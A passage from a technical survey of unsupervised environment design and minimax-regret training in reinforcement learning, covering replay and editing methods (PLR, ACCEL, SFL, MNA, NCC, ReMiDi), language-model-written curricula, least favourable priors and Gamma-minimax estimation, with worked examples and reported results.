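$$P_i = (1-\tau)\,\frac{(1/\mathrm{rank}_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j (1/\mathrm{rank}_j)^{1/\beta}} + \tau\,\frac{c - C_i}{\sum_j (c - C_j)}$$

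c is the current count of draws, C the count when the level was last drawn, τ the weight on staleness, and β a temperature that controls how strongly the draw favours the top ranks. The staleness term matters because a level's score is out of date as soon as the student changes. With a buffer of 8,000 levels and β = 1, the top-ranked level gets about 10% of the score-based draws and the hundredth about 0.1%.

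Standard PLR also trains the student on the random levels. The robust version trains it only on levels the adversary has selected, as in the minimax-regret game. If the scores were exact regrets and training reached an equilibrium, the result would be a minimax-regret policy. But Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, observe that replay methods tend to work best when the student also trains on some unfiltered random levels, so the version closer to the theory is often not the one that performs best.

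PLR can only find levels that its random generator produces. ACCEL, a 2022 extension, adds an editing step. It takes high-scoring levels, makes small random changes such as adding or removing a wall, and lets the student play the results. Edited levels with high scores enter the buffer, where ACCEL can edit them again. Through many small changes, ACCEL can produce complex mazes that a random generator would almost never produce.

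### Why a learned adversary is hard to train

Replay and editing became popular partly because PAIRED's learned adversary often performed poorly. Mediratta and colleagues point out that the adversary must set more than 169 parameters to build a maze before it gets any reward. Meanwhile, the two agents whose returns determine this reward keep changing. The adversary often settles too early on a narrow range of designs, and in one maze experiment its levels became sparser during training.

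A car-racing experiment failed in a different way. The adversary drew tracks by placing 12 control points, and the protagonist fell behind the antagonist early and never caught up. After about two million steps, the tracks became simpler. After five million, the protagonist still could not drive simple round tracks that were easy for the antagonist. The protagonist did have high regret on these tracks, but the assumption that a student will learn from the levels where its regret is highest did not hold.

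Mediratta and colleagues' two remedies, a reward for varied behaviour (an entropy bonus) and imitation of the antagonist, address these problems. Across all 12 test mazes in their 25-wall experiment, the average success rates were:

| Method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% |
| PAIRED with imitation | 18% |
| PAIRED with entropy bonus | 45% |
| PAIRED with both | 59% |
| Robust PLR | 64% |

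Imitation helped only when combined with the entropy bonus. In car racing, the best version, in which both agents imitated each other, clearly beat robust PLR. The researchers also replaced the adversary with ACCEL's random editor while keeping the antagonist gap as the score. This did worse than ACCEL, which uses PVL, so the antagonist gap seems to be no better a guide to useful levels than PVL, which takes less compute.

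DEGen, the method in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, makes the adversary's task easier by building the maze while the student explores it. The adversary fills in a square only when it comes into the student's view, so it wastes no choices on places the student never sees, and it is rewarded soon after each choice. Training with DEGen takes about four times as long as with PLR or ACCEL.

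DEGen's adversary sees where the student has gone before placing the next wall, so a guarantee for levels fixed in advance does not automatically apply to DEGen.

### Levels that the student solves only sometimes

Rutherford and colleagues tested whether PVL and MaxMC select useful levels. Their environment, JaxNav, simulates a wheeled robot that has to reach a goal using laser scanner readings. They took the best agent from a set of PLR runs with MaxMC and collected 2,500 random levels, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1. They then ran the agent on every level for another 512 steps in ten parallel copies and compared the PVL and MaxMC scores with the success rates.

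MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate. Regret should instead fall, since it is roughly 1 − p on a level with success rate p if a perfect policy always succeeds. PVL was somewhat higher on levels that the agent solved intermittently, but it varied so much that many fully solved levels also scored highly. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function is the cause, since an agent with such a limited view cannot estimate its future return well. The analysis covers only one trained agent in one environment, and it compares the scores with success rates because exact regret is not available there.

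They proposed selecting levels by learnability instead:

$$\text{learnability} = p\,(1-p)$$

Learnability, p(1 − p), is highest, at 0.25, when the agent's success rate p is 50%, and it falls to 0.09 when p is 10% or 90%. One justification for this formula is that p measures how often the agent experiences success and 1 − p measures how much it can still improve. Georgios Tzannetos and colleagues showed in 2023 that, in two simple learning settings, choosing the level with the highest learnability maximises the expected improvement at each training step.

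The resulting algorithm, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), alternates between selecting levels and training on them. By default, it runs the policy on 5,000 random levels for 2,000 steps each and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. It then makes 50 training updates, each on 256 levels, half from this selection and half random. SFL measures the success rate directly, so its choice of levels doesn't depend on the value function.

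SFL did better than domain randomization, PLR and ACCEL in single-robot JaxNav, multi-robot JaxNav and two families of grid worlds, with five or ten training runs per method. In multi-robot JaxNav, PLR and ACCEL did not beat domain randomization. SFL's extra test episodes were practical because the simulators run very fast on graphics processors. In single-robot JaxNav, robust PLR took 80% longer than SFL.

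However, SFL gives up the minimax guarantee. Maze A in the example above has a learnability of 0, so SFL would train on it only if it was one of the random levels. The student could finish training with a regret of 0.9 on that maze, and SFL would not detect it.

Even so, Rutherford and colleagues proposed a test closer to the minimax criterion than the usual small set of hand-designed mazes. They sample 10,000 random solvable levels, run the policy ten times on each, and select the levels where it did worst, for example the worst 1%. They then run the policy again on those levels, because it will have done badly on some of them only through bad luck. The average success rate in this second run is the conditional value at risk (CVaR). SFL significantly outperformed the other methods on this measure. Still, minimax regret depends on the single worst level, and a random sample may contain none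 of the structured mazes that are hardest to solve.

### Better estimates of regret

Other researchers have kept regret as the target and tried to estimate it better. Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), from *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, starts from a lower bound. If the environment is deterministic and V is exactly right, then

$$\mathrm{Regret} \ge \max_{n}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k r_k + \gamma^n V(s_n)\Big) - V(s_0)$$

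where s is the state at each step. The optimal policy could do at least as well as going to the most promising state the student reached and continuing from there as the student usually does. Suppose the student's expected return is 0.3 at the start. It reaches a doorway where its expected return is 0.7, then turns back and fails. Ignoring discounting, its regret is at least 0.4, even though this episode earned nothing.

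In practice V is an estimate, and if it is too high, an unsolvable level can get a high score. MNA therefore sets the score to zero on any level the student has never solved. This protects it from unsolvable levels, but it also means maze A still scores 0.

The table shows average success rates over eight hand-designed test mazes, with eight training runs per method. In the harder version of the task, the agent has to find a key and unlock a door to reach the goal. The researchers trained only the three strongest MNA methods on the largest mazes.

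| Method | Ordinary mazes | Key and door, 13 × 13 | Key and door, 21 × 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 76% | 52% | – |
| SFL | 88% | 68% | – |
| PLR with PVL | 75% | 3% | – |
| PLR with MaxMC | 83% | 29% | – |
| PLR with MNA | 92% | 84% | 43% |
| ACCEL with PVL | 87% | 45% | – |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 86% | 72% | – |
| ACCEL with MNA | 91% | 90% | 31% |
| Learned adversary, whole maze at once, MNA | 34% | 8% | – |
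| DEGen with MNA | 96% | 93% | 80% |

The choice of regret estimate matters little in ordinary mazes but a great deal when only a small share of random levels require the key. In these mazes, PLR with PVL or MaxMC did worse than training on random levels. DEGen's learned adversary had a clear advantage in the largest mazes, where useful levels are hardest to find by chance. Students trained with domain randomization reached the goal in 51% of attempts on Labyrinth in this experiment, compared with 0% in Dennis and colleagues' 2020 experiment. The two experiments differ in several ways, but PAIRED's original lead may be partly due to how the students were trained.

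MNA's advantage did not extend to Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. ACCEL solved about 52% of attempts on 20 test puzzles with MaxMC and substantially fewer with MNA, while SFL solved about 2%. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, and many of the solvable ones are probably hard already, so a score that favours hard levels helps less. The guarantee that an equilibrium student can solve every solvable level requires exact regret, and no corresponding result exists for MNA.

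Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, split regret into an error in the value estimate, a gap in immediate reward and a gap in future value, and argue that PVL captures only the first. Their method trains a second network to predict what the student will observe next and adds its average prediction error to PVL. It also gives priority to levels with high "co-learnability", meaning that training on them seems to help on other levels. If training on one level coincides with a fall in estimated regret from 0.5 to 0.3 on a second, replayed level and no change on a third, the first level's co-learnability is the average fall, 0.1.

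TRACED otherwise follows ACCEL. After 10,000 updates each, its average success rate on 12 test mazes was 22% higher than ACCEL's in relative terms, and it took 6% more computing time. It also did better than domain randomization, robust PLR and a method that generates levels with a diffusion model. It has no minimax guarantee. Co-learnability moves the choice of levels away from maximum regret by design, and in an environment with random events, prediction error can stay high even when the student already acts optimally.

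### Does training converge?

Even a perfect estimate of regret would not ensure that training reaches an equilibrium. Dennis and colleagues' proof assumes the student chooses from a finite list of deterministic policies. A real student is a neural network whose policy is stochastic and changes gradually during training, and PAIRED's adversary is another such network. Monette and colleagues argue that a game between two networks is unlikely to settle at an equilibrium.

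In their method, NCC, the adversary is simply a list of probabilities y, one for each of the N levels in a fixed buffer. With x for the student's weights, the game is

$$\min_x \max_y\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,\mathrm{Regret}(\pi_x,\theta_i) + \alpha H(y)$$

H is the entropy of the list, which is highest when all levels are equally likely. Without this term, the adversary would put all its probability on the worst level and jump to another as soon as the student improved. With it, the best list gives each level a probability proportional to exp(Regret/α). If α is 0.05 and three levels have regrets of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, their probabilities are about 88%, 12% and almost zero.

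This smoothness makes a convergence proof possible. The proof assumes that the buffer and the episodes are finite, that the policy changes smoothly with its weights and gives every action some minimum probability, and that the adversary learns much faster than the student. Under these assumptions, training at some point reaches a policy where the gradient of the student's worst-case objective is smaller than any chosen tolerance ε. The required number of iterations grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving the tolerance can take 16 times as many iterations.

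Monette and colleagues describe this as the field's first convergence guarantee, but it does not ensure that training finds a minimax-regret policy. A policy with a small gradient may be only a local optimum, with much better policies elsewhere. The theorem shows that training passes through such a policy, which may not be the final one. It also covers only the levels in the buffer. The entropy term can change the objective by up to α log N. With N = 4,000 levels and α = 0.05, which are among the settings used in the maze experiments, the change can reach 0.41, while regret cannot exceed 1.

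The practical version of NCC swaps new levels into the buffer and uses a more elaborate training algorithm. Both changes depart from the convergence theorem's assumptions, but keeping to those assumptions made performance worse. Monette and colleagues compared this version with domain randomization, PLR and SFL over ten training runs. In mazes, where they could compute exact regret, NCC with regret did much better than every other method on the CVaR test. In a harder family of grid worlds, NCC beat the other methods only when it selected levels by learnability, which the theorem does not cover.

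The maze result is the best evidence so far that maximising true regret makes a policy more robust on its worst levels. But when Monette and colleagues used exact regret in PLR, it performed no better than with MaxMC. How a method turns scores into training levels therefore seems to matter as well as how accurate the scores are.

### Levels written by language models

The methods so far adjust the parameters of an environment that a person has designed. Language models can write new environments as computer programs, which gives an adversary far more freedom.

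In *COvolve*, GPT-5.2 writes both the levels and the policies as Python code. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes several candidate policies for the latest level, and the algorithm keeps the best.
2. Every policy in the archive plays every level in the archive, 100 times each.
3. The algorithm computes the mixture of policies with the highest worst-case success rate.
4. The model writes several new levels, and the algorithm keeps the one where this mixture does worst.

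For example, suppose one policy succeeds 100% of the time on level 1 and 20% on level 2, while another succeeds 30% of the time on level 1 and 90% on level 2. Neither policy alone guarantees a success rate above 30%. Using the first policy with probability 3/7 and the second with probability 4/7 gives a success rate of 60% on both levels.

The calculation in step 3 solves the maximin problem exactly, but only for the policies and levels in the archive. It uses success rates, not regret, so it has no built-in protection against unsolvable levels. The researchers instead restrict the model to helper functions that keep every level solvable.

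*COvolve* compares its mixture of policies with two simpler versions of the method, one that uses only the latest policy and one that uses all policies equally often. In a simulated town it had not seen before, the mixture scored 0.71 for driving, while the latest policy scored 0.62 and the equal mixture 0.13. On three standard mazes, the mixture and the latest policy both scored 1.00. These figures come from only two runs, and *COvolve* does not compare the mixture with a regret-based method.

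*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) uses a language model only to generate levels and trains a neural network as the student. The student learns to play Craftax, a survival game in which players need basic tools and skills before they can attempt anything advanced. The method, DiCode, picks an earlier level from those the student solves at least half the time, favouring levels with high learnability. It then tells the language model how well the student is doing and asks for a new variant. One early level gave the student ready-made workstations and nearby resources for making iron armour, and the next version removed them. A fifth of the training always takes place in the ordinary game.

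After two billion steps, DiCode's students averaged a return of 48.55 on 1,024 new Craftax worlds across eight training runs. They defeated the gnome warrior, a late-game enemy, in 15% of episodes, while no other method's students defeated it. Ordinary training without a curriculum was the best comparison method, with a return of 41.59. PLR, SFL and domain randomization did no better, although they could only choose among random worlds of the same kind as the test worlds.

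When the language model received no information about the student or the earlier level, the average return fell to 41.12. The gain therefore came from adapting the levels to the student, not merely from having a language model invent them. DiCode has no minimax objective and was evaluated on average performance, not the worst case. The paper also acknowledges a flaw in learnability. If pure chance decides a level, the success rate can stay near one half forever, so the level keeps its maximum score even though the student has nothing left to learn.

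### The largest curricula

Automatic curricula have also helped to train much more general agents. The best-known example is DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (2023), which learned to adapt to new tasks on a human timescale within an open-ended task space. Mediratta and colleagues class it as a method that seeks out high-regret environments, and it also uses meta-learning at large scale, so it combines the two routes to robustness. But computing exact regret is infeasible in such a large task space. Although the agent's success is evidence that automatic curricula work at scale, we can infer little from it about the agent's regret on its worst task.

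In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a generator for an even larger task space, with about 100 billion research tasks for AI agents, such as inventing a loss function that works on datasets the agent has not seen. They suggest using it for automatic curricula, but their own experiment drew tasks at random to improve an agent's prompt. Prompts developed on a wider range of tasks worked better, including in research areas not used to develop them. Selecting these tasks by regret would be harder than selecting mazes, because regret is measured against the best possible return, which here is that of the best algorithm anyone could discover for the task.

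## On what prior does a minimax-regret policy act?

Meta-training on a fixed distribution of tasks trains a network towards a Bayes-optimal policy for that distribution. In minimax-regret environment design, the distribution changes whenever the adversary responds to the student. If training reaches an equilibrium, the distribution stops changing and acts as the student's prior, as it would in meta-training, although nobody chose it.

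### Regret and return under a fixed distribution

Let P(θ) be the probability that the adversary chooses level θ. The student's expected regret is

$$\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\theta) = \sum_\theta P(\theta)\max_{\pi'}U_\theta(\pi') - \sum_\theta P(\theta)\,U_\theta(\pi)$$

The first sum on the right does not depend on the student's policy π, so the policy that minimises expected regret also maximises expected return. This is the Bayes-optimal policy for P.

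At a Nash equilibrium, the student cannot lower its expected regret by changing its policy, so its policy is Bayes-optimal for the adversary's distribution. That distribution is a least favourable prior, meaning that it maximises the lowest expected regret any policy can achieve. *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (Androulakis and Dimitrakakis, 2014) proposed worst-case priors for agents that act over many steps without knowing which prior to hold.

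Suppose the student and adversary are at an approximate equilibrium, where the student could lower its expected regret by at most ε and the adversary could raise it by at most δ. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that the student's worst-case regret is then at most ε + δ above the minimum. The proof assumes that the student can identify the level, but the same argument works when it cannot. In practice, δ is harder to bound than ε because it depends on levels that the adversary may never have found.

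### When the minimax theorem applies

In the definition of minimax regret, the student commits to a policy and the adversary responds. With a least favourable prior the order is reversed, and the student responds to a known distribution. The minimax theorem gives conditions under which the order makes no difference:

$$\min_\pi \max_P \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}[\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\theta)] = \max_P \min_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}[\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\theta)]$$

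*Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) proved this for finitely many levels with finitely many states and actions, a known reward function and a fixed number of steps. In this setting there are finitely many deterministic policies, and any random policy is equivalent to a mixture of them. Expected regret is linear in both the mixture weights and the level probabilities, as the standard theorem requires. The policy must be able to use its whole history, because an agent that tosses a coin at the start to choose a plan must remember which plan it chose.

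*Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to continuous states, actions and parameters. The set of parameters must be compact, and regret must be bounded and vary continuously with the parameters. A robot whose friction coefficient can take any value between two limits would meet these conditions if a tiny change in friction never caused a jump in regret. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) contains a similar result for bandits whose rewards change over time.

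The equality can fail if policies must be deterministic. In Dennis and colleagues' example with five levels and six policies, the steady policy has a worst-case regret of 25, the lowest of any deterministic policy. But under any prior, at least one risky policy has an expected regret of 20 or less. The steady policy is therefore the minimax-regret choice among deterministic policies, but it is not Bayes-optimal for any prior.

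These theorems also do not cover neural networks. Averaging the weights of two networks generally does not produce a mixture of their policies, so the set of policies a network can represent may lack the convexity the theorems require. If training still reaches an equilibrium, the student is Bayes-optimal only among the policies its architecture can represent.

### The prior behind the payoff table

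For the payoff table with policies A, B and C, we can find the least favourable prior by hand. If level 1 has probability w, the expected regrets are 0.6w for A, 0.4(1 − w) for B and 0.1 + 0.25w for C. The table shows the best policy at several values of w.

| Probability of level 1 | Bayes-optimal policy | Its expected regret | Its expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0 | 0.400 |
| 2/7 | A or C | 0.171 | 0.400 |
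| 6/13 | B or C | 0.215 | 0.462 |
| 1/2 | B | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| 1 | B | 0 | 1.000 |

The expected regret of the best policy peaks at w = 6/13, so this is the least favourable prior for regret. For return, a prior is least favourable if it makes the best expected return as low as possible. Any w from 0 to 2/7 does this, since A then guarantees 0.4 and no policy does better. So the maximin agent behaves as if level 2 were much more likely than level 1, or even certain, while the minimax-regret agent behaves as if the two were almost equally likely.

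At w = 6/13, B, C and every mixture of them have the same expected return. All of these policies are Bayes-optimal for the least favourable prior, but B alone has a worst-case regret of 0.4, compared with 0.215 for the right mixture of B and C. Bayes-optimality for this prior is therefore necessary for minimax regret but not sufficient.

How the adversary would respond to the other mixtures determines which one is right. If the student always followed B, the adversary would switch to level 2 and raise the regret to 0.4. A network meta-trained on a frozen copy of the adversary's final distribution would face no such response, so it could settle on B without being penalized in training.

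Kleine Buening and colleagues give the same warning, and their experiments support it. In small problems with five steps and two possible environments, the minimax-regret policy was a mixture of two Bayes-optimal policies, and its expected regret was the same under every prior. They also compared an adversarially trained policy with one trained on a uniform prior and one trained on the adversary's final prior, using an infinite set of environments with five states, two actions and 1,000 steps. The adversarially trained policy was the most robust across six test priors. Exact solutions are intractable in this setting, so the result shows only that the approximate method helped.

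The problem disappears when only one policy is Bayes-optimal for the least favourable prior. This holds for prediction under log loss, where the Bayesian mixture is the unique optimum. Suppose a network must predict one flip of a coin that is either fair or has heads on both sides. The least favourable prior gives the two-headed coin a probability of 0.6, so the Bayesian prediction for heads is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Whichever coin it is, the expected loss is 0.32 bits higher than for a predictor that knows the coin. An even prior would lead to a prediction of 0.75, which raises this excess loss to 0.42 bits if the coin is two-headed and lowers it to 0.21 if it is fair. Ordinary meta-training on the 0.6 prior would therefore produce the minimax predictor without an adversary.

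*Misspecified Universal Learning* (2026) covers predictors whose data may come from a source outside the model class used to measure regret. The minimax regret is still a maximum over priors, but these priors are over the wider set of sources. The loss of the best model in the class does not depend on the prediction, so it does not affect the predictor's choice, as with the best return on each level above. A least favourable prior can therefore exist without realizability, as long as it covers the sources that may occur.

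### A prior that is not a belief

It is tempting to read the least favourable prior as what a cautious agent believes about the world. A classical example, which Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann studied in 1950, shows why this is a mistake. A statistician sees X heads in n flips of a coin and must estimate its probability of heads, p. The loss is the squared error. Someone who knew p would have no error, so regret and loss are the same. The minimax estimator is

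$$\hat p = \frac{X + \sqrt n/2}{n + \sqrt n}$$

This is the Bayesian estimate for the prior Beta(√n/2, √n/2). A Beta(a, b) prior acts like a heads and b tails seen in advance, and Beta(1, 1) is uniform. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias:

$$\frac{np(1-p)}{(n+\sqrt n)^2} + \frac{n(\tfrac12-p)^2}{(n+\sqrt n)^2} = \frac{1}{4(\sqrt n+1)^2}$$

The result does not depend on p, so the estimator is minimax. An estimator with a smaller worst-case error would have a smaller error for every coin, and therefore a smaller average error under the Beta prior, but the Bayesian estimate already has the smallest average error under that prior.

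For four flips, the prior is Beta(1, 1) and the estimate is (X + 1)/6, the same rule that a network learns from coins with uniformly distributed biases. The prior is Beta(5, 5) for 100 flips, with a standard deviation of 0.15 around one half, and Beta(50, 50) for 10,000 flips, with a standard deviation of 0.05. But planning to flip a coin more often is no reason to think it is closer to fair. The prior narrows because the adversary chooses it to make the coin hard to estimate, and the more flips there are, the narrower the prior must be to still pull the estimate away from the data.

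The prior also depends on the loss. If we divide the squared error by p(1 − p), so that errors count for more when the coin is very biased, the observed frequency X/n becomes minimax. It is the Bayesian estimate for the uniform prior, whatever the number of flips.

Protecting against the worst case increases the error in other cases. After 100 flips, the minimax estimator has an expected squared error of 0.00207 for every coin. The observed frequency has an error of 0.0025 for a fair coin but only 0.0009 for a coin with p = 0.1, and it is more accurate whenever p is below about 0.29 or above about 0.71.

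Kleine Buening and colleagues searched for the worst prior for a Bayes-optimal agent in bandit problems, among priors that give each arm an independent Beta distribution. With two arms and a discount factor of 0.9, the worst prior was about Beta(0.8, 0.8) for each arm. Adding arms or raising the discount factor increased both parameters. As in coin estimation, the worst prior changes with the length and structure of the task, even if the agent's information about the arms stays the same. The distribution of levels at the end of minimax-regret training therefore does not predict which levels the student will meet in use.

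### When regret cannot be reduced

The expected regret of a policy under a prior has two parts. The first is reducible regret, the shortfall in return compared with the Bayes-optimal policy, and training can remove it. The second is the expected regret of the Bayes-optimal policy, which *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* calls irreducible regret. It arises when levels that look the same to the agent require different actions. The objective of maximising regret does not lead an adversary to prefer levels with reducible regret.

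*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, by Beukman, Coward and colleagues, uses T-mazes to illustrate the problem. The agent must turn left or right at a junction without seeing the goal, and it earns 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one. Two of the mazes look identical, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. Turning left or right at random has an average return of 0, and therefore a regret of 1, in both mazes. No policy has a smaller worst-case regret. Always turning left, for example, has a regret of 2 when the goal is on the right.

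Suppose the adversary can also choose ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns at most 0.9, so regret cannot exceed 0.9 even if the student never moves. At equilibrium the adversary chooses each T-maze half the time and never chooses an ordinary maze. A student that turns at random in T-mazes satisfies minimax regret whether it solves every ordinary maze or stands still in all of them. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

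The least favourable prior assigns ordinary mazes zero probability, so Bayes-optimality does not constrain what the student does in them. The general guarantee is also weak. On any distribution of levels, a minimax-regret policy's expected return falls short of the best possible by at most the minimax regret minus the distribution's irreducible regret. If a single policy could solve all the ordinary mazes perfectly, their irreducible regret would be 0, and the permitted shortfall would be the full minimax regret of 1.0, which is more than the whole reward.

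This does not contradict the theorem that a minimax-regret policy succeeds wherever success is possible, because the two T-mazes violate the theorem's assumption that one policy can succeed on every solvable level.

Changing the score or smoothing the adversary's choices solves only part of the problem. Monette and colleagues cite stagnation as a reason to consider learnability instead of regret, but T-mazes have the highest possible learnability for a student that turns at random. An entropy term like the one in NCC keeps every level's probability above zero. With α = 0.05, though, an ordinary maze with a regret of 0.9 would get about 14% of a T-maze's probability. Once its regret had fallen to 0.5, it would get less than 0.01%, so training on it would almost stop while the student still had much to learn.

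### Why the agent should not recalculate

If minimax regret were applied again after every observation, to the levels that are still possible, a student in an ordinary maze would ignore the T-mazes as soon as it could rule them out. Beukman and colleagues show that this remedy can also destroy the original guarantee.

In their example, an agent receives one signal, which is correct 99% of the time, and then bets $100 on which of two levels it is in. Betting on the level the signal indicates has an expected return of $98 in both levels. An agent that knew the level would win $100, so the regret is only $2. If the agent recalculates after seeing the signal, both levels are still possible, and a wrong bet has a regret of $200. The minimax-regret choice is then to bet on each level with probability one half, which ignores the signal. This policy has a regret of $100 in both levels if the agent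 follows it from the start.

The recalculation fails because it discards how strongly the signal favours one level. The naive infra-Bayesian update loses the same kind of information in the urn example. A student trained over whole episodes does not need to recalculate, because its policy is Bayes-optimal for a prior held at the start and remains optimal when that prior is updated by Bayes' rule. In this example, a Bayesian agent with any prior between 1% and 99% on the first level also bets on the level that the signal indicates.

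### Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret

Beukman and colleagues therefore begin with an equilibrium of the ordinary minimax-regret game and fix the student's behaviour in every history that can occur on the levels the adversary used. They then solve a refined game in which the adversary may choose only from the remaining levels and the student may change its behaviour only in other histories. They repeat this step until the adversaries have together used every level. The result is a Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret policy.

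Three results describe what this achieves:

- Each round leaves the student's regret unchanged on the levels from earlier rounds, because its behaviour there is fixed.
- The worst regret on the remaining levels never rises, because the student can always keep its previous policy. The final policy is therefore still a minimax-regret policy.
- In every history that can occur under the final policy, the student acts optimally for some belief about the level, and it updates this belief by Bayes' rule where possible.

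The last result replaces the single prior with a sequence of priors, one from each round. In a given history, the student acts on the prior from the earliest round in which that history could occur. For the T-mazes, this prior is an even split between left and right, and for ordinary mazes it is a distribution over ordinary mazes.

A small experiment with six levels illustrates the difference. In each level, the agent sees one observation and chooses action A or B. Each observation appears in two levels.

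| Observation | Rewards for A and B in one level | Rewards for A and B in the other | Smallest possible worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 and 0.1 | 0.7 and −0.7 | 0.175 |
| 2 | −0.7 and 0.7 | 0.1 and −0.1 | 0.175 |
| 3 | −1.0 and 1.0 | 1.0 and −1.0 | 1.0 |

After observation 1, the best policy chooses A seven times in eight. Ordinary minimax regret doesn't require this, because the third pair forces a worst-case regret of 1.0, so any behaviour that keeps regret at or below 1.0 on the first two pairs is equally acceptable. In the experiment, the ordinary adversary soon chose only the third pair, and the student never reached the lowest possible regret on the other two. With refinement, the student reached it on all three. When each level had its own observation, ordinary minimax-regret training alone reduced regret to zero on every level.

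### The ReMiDi algorithm and its results

Refining Minimax Regret Distributions (ReMiDi) is the practical version. It uses robust PLR as follows:

1. Run robust PLR for a fixed number of iterations, and assume that it has roughly converged.
2. Start a new buffer. For each candidate level, repeat the student's actions on the levels in the earlier buffers and compare the observations.
3. Reject the candidate if its entire history matches that of an earlier level. Otherwise, let it compete for a place in the buffer by regret, as usual.
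4. Train the student only on the parts of each history that differ from those in earlier buffers.
5. After the same number of iterations, start another buffer, up to a fixed limit.

Beukman and colleagues compared ReMiDi with robust PLR and an adversary that minimises return, using ten training runs per method. The maze experiments used exact regrets. When half of the randomly generated levels were T-mazes, robust PLR trained almost exclusively on T-mazes and did poorly on ordinary test mazes, while ReMiDi went on to train on other levels and did much better. In another test, the adversary could blindfold the agent by replacing its observations with zeros. Robust PLR trained mostly on blindfolded levels and still solved many test mazes, but fewer than ReMiDi.

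The clearest result comes from a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. The agent earns 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other when it can see the answer, and 10 or −10 when it can't. Random guessing has a regret of about 19.7 when the answer is hidden, and regret can't exceed 2 when the answer is visible. An agent that guesses at random even when it can see the answer is therefore a minimax-regret agent. Robust PLR produced an agent much like this, while ReMiDi's agent always chose the correct lever when the answer was visible.

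In the robotics test, the adversary could disturb a walking robot's actions or end the episode with an unpredictable reward of 10,000 or −10,000. The table shows the average return for walking without disturbances.

| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Return-minimising adversary | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

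Beukman and colleagues designed these experiments to have high irreducible regret, so the results show that stagnation can happen and that ReMiDi can overcome it, but not how common it is. They acknowledge that stagnation has not been a major problem in most earlier benchmarks. In many of these, one policy can do well on every level, and crude regret estimates may also keep the adversary from concentrating on the levels with the highest true regret. The researchers expect stagnation to matter more as the estimates improve and the environments become more complex.

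In theory, the method may need as many rounds as there are levels, and each round has to reach an equilibrium. The maze experiments used four buffers. ReMiDi also trains a single network without returning to earlier buffers, so later training could damage behaviour that is fixed in the theory.

The harder requirement is knowing whether a history could have occurred on an earlier level. Repeating the student's actions settles this only if the environment is deterministic. With random events, almost any history might be possible on almost any level, which would leave the student nothing to change in the refined game. Beukman and colleagues suggest learning a model of how probable each history is on the earlier levels and treating very improbable ones as new. The threshold would then determine how much of the original minimax guarantee the student gives up.

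## Have networks been trained to hedge against a set of priors?

In minimax-regret environment design, the adversary may choose any distribution over levels, while ordinary meta-training fixes one distribution in advance. An agent with partial knowledge of the probabilities needs an adversary that chooses from a restricted set of priors. Herbert Robbins proposed a criterion for this case in 1951, long before anyone trained a network to meet it. A procedure is Gamma-minimax if it has the smallest worst-case average loss over a set of priors called Γ. Such a procedure is Bayes-optimal when Γ contains one prior and minimax when Γ contains every prior.

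### A statistician trained against Nature

Luedtke, Carone and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to learn from data*, trained networks to act as statisticians. Their method, adversarial Monte Carlo meta-learning, follows Wald's description of statistics as a game. A player called Nature picks a distribution P, and the statistician sees data drawn from P and has to estimate something about it. The risk R(T, P) is the average loss of procedure T when the data come from P, for example its mean squared error. The objective is

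$$\min_T \max_P R(T,P)$$

The network takes a whole data set as input and outputs an estimate, so training produces a procedure that works for any data set of that kind. The network receives real data only after training.

Suppose a statistician sees a single number X from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean between −1 and 1. The worst-case prior gives the means −1 and 1 equal probability, and the minimax estimate is the posterior mean under that prior, tanh(X). Its expected squared error is at most 0.45, compared with 1 for reporting X itself. In problems of this type, with ranges of various widths, the trained network's largest expected squared error was within 5% of the minimum possible.

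Luedtke and colleagues describe three ways to train:

- Nested minimax algorithms search for the distribution where the current procedure does worst, then adjust the procedure to reduce its risk there.
- Nested maximin algorithms build up a least favourable prior and compute the Bayes procedure for each version of it. This soon becomes too expensive, because the number of points such a prior needs can grow exponentially with the number of unknown parameters.
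- Alternating algorithms represent Nature's prior by a second network, which turns random noise into a distribution P. Each round adjusts the statistician to lower the average risk under the current prior, and then adjusts Nature to raise it.

They mostly used alternating algorithms, which don't have to search for the worst distribution at every step. None of the three needs a stand-in for the best possible policy, such as PAIRED's antagonist, because risk equals regret in these problems, as it does in estimating a coin's bias.

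Their convergence theorem covers nested minimax training when the risk is convex in the procedure and the choice of procedures is almost unrestricted. After K updates, the best procedure so far has an expected worst-case risk that exceeds the minimum by an amount of order

$$K^{-1/2}\log K$$

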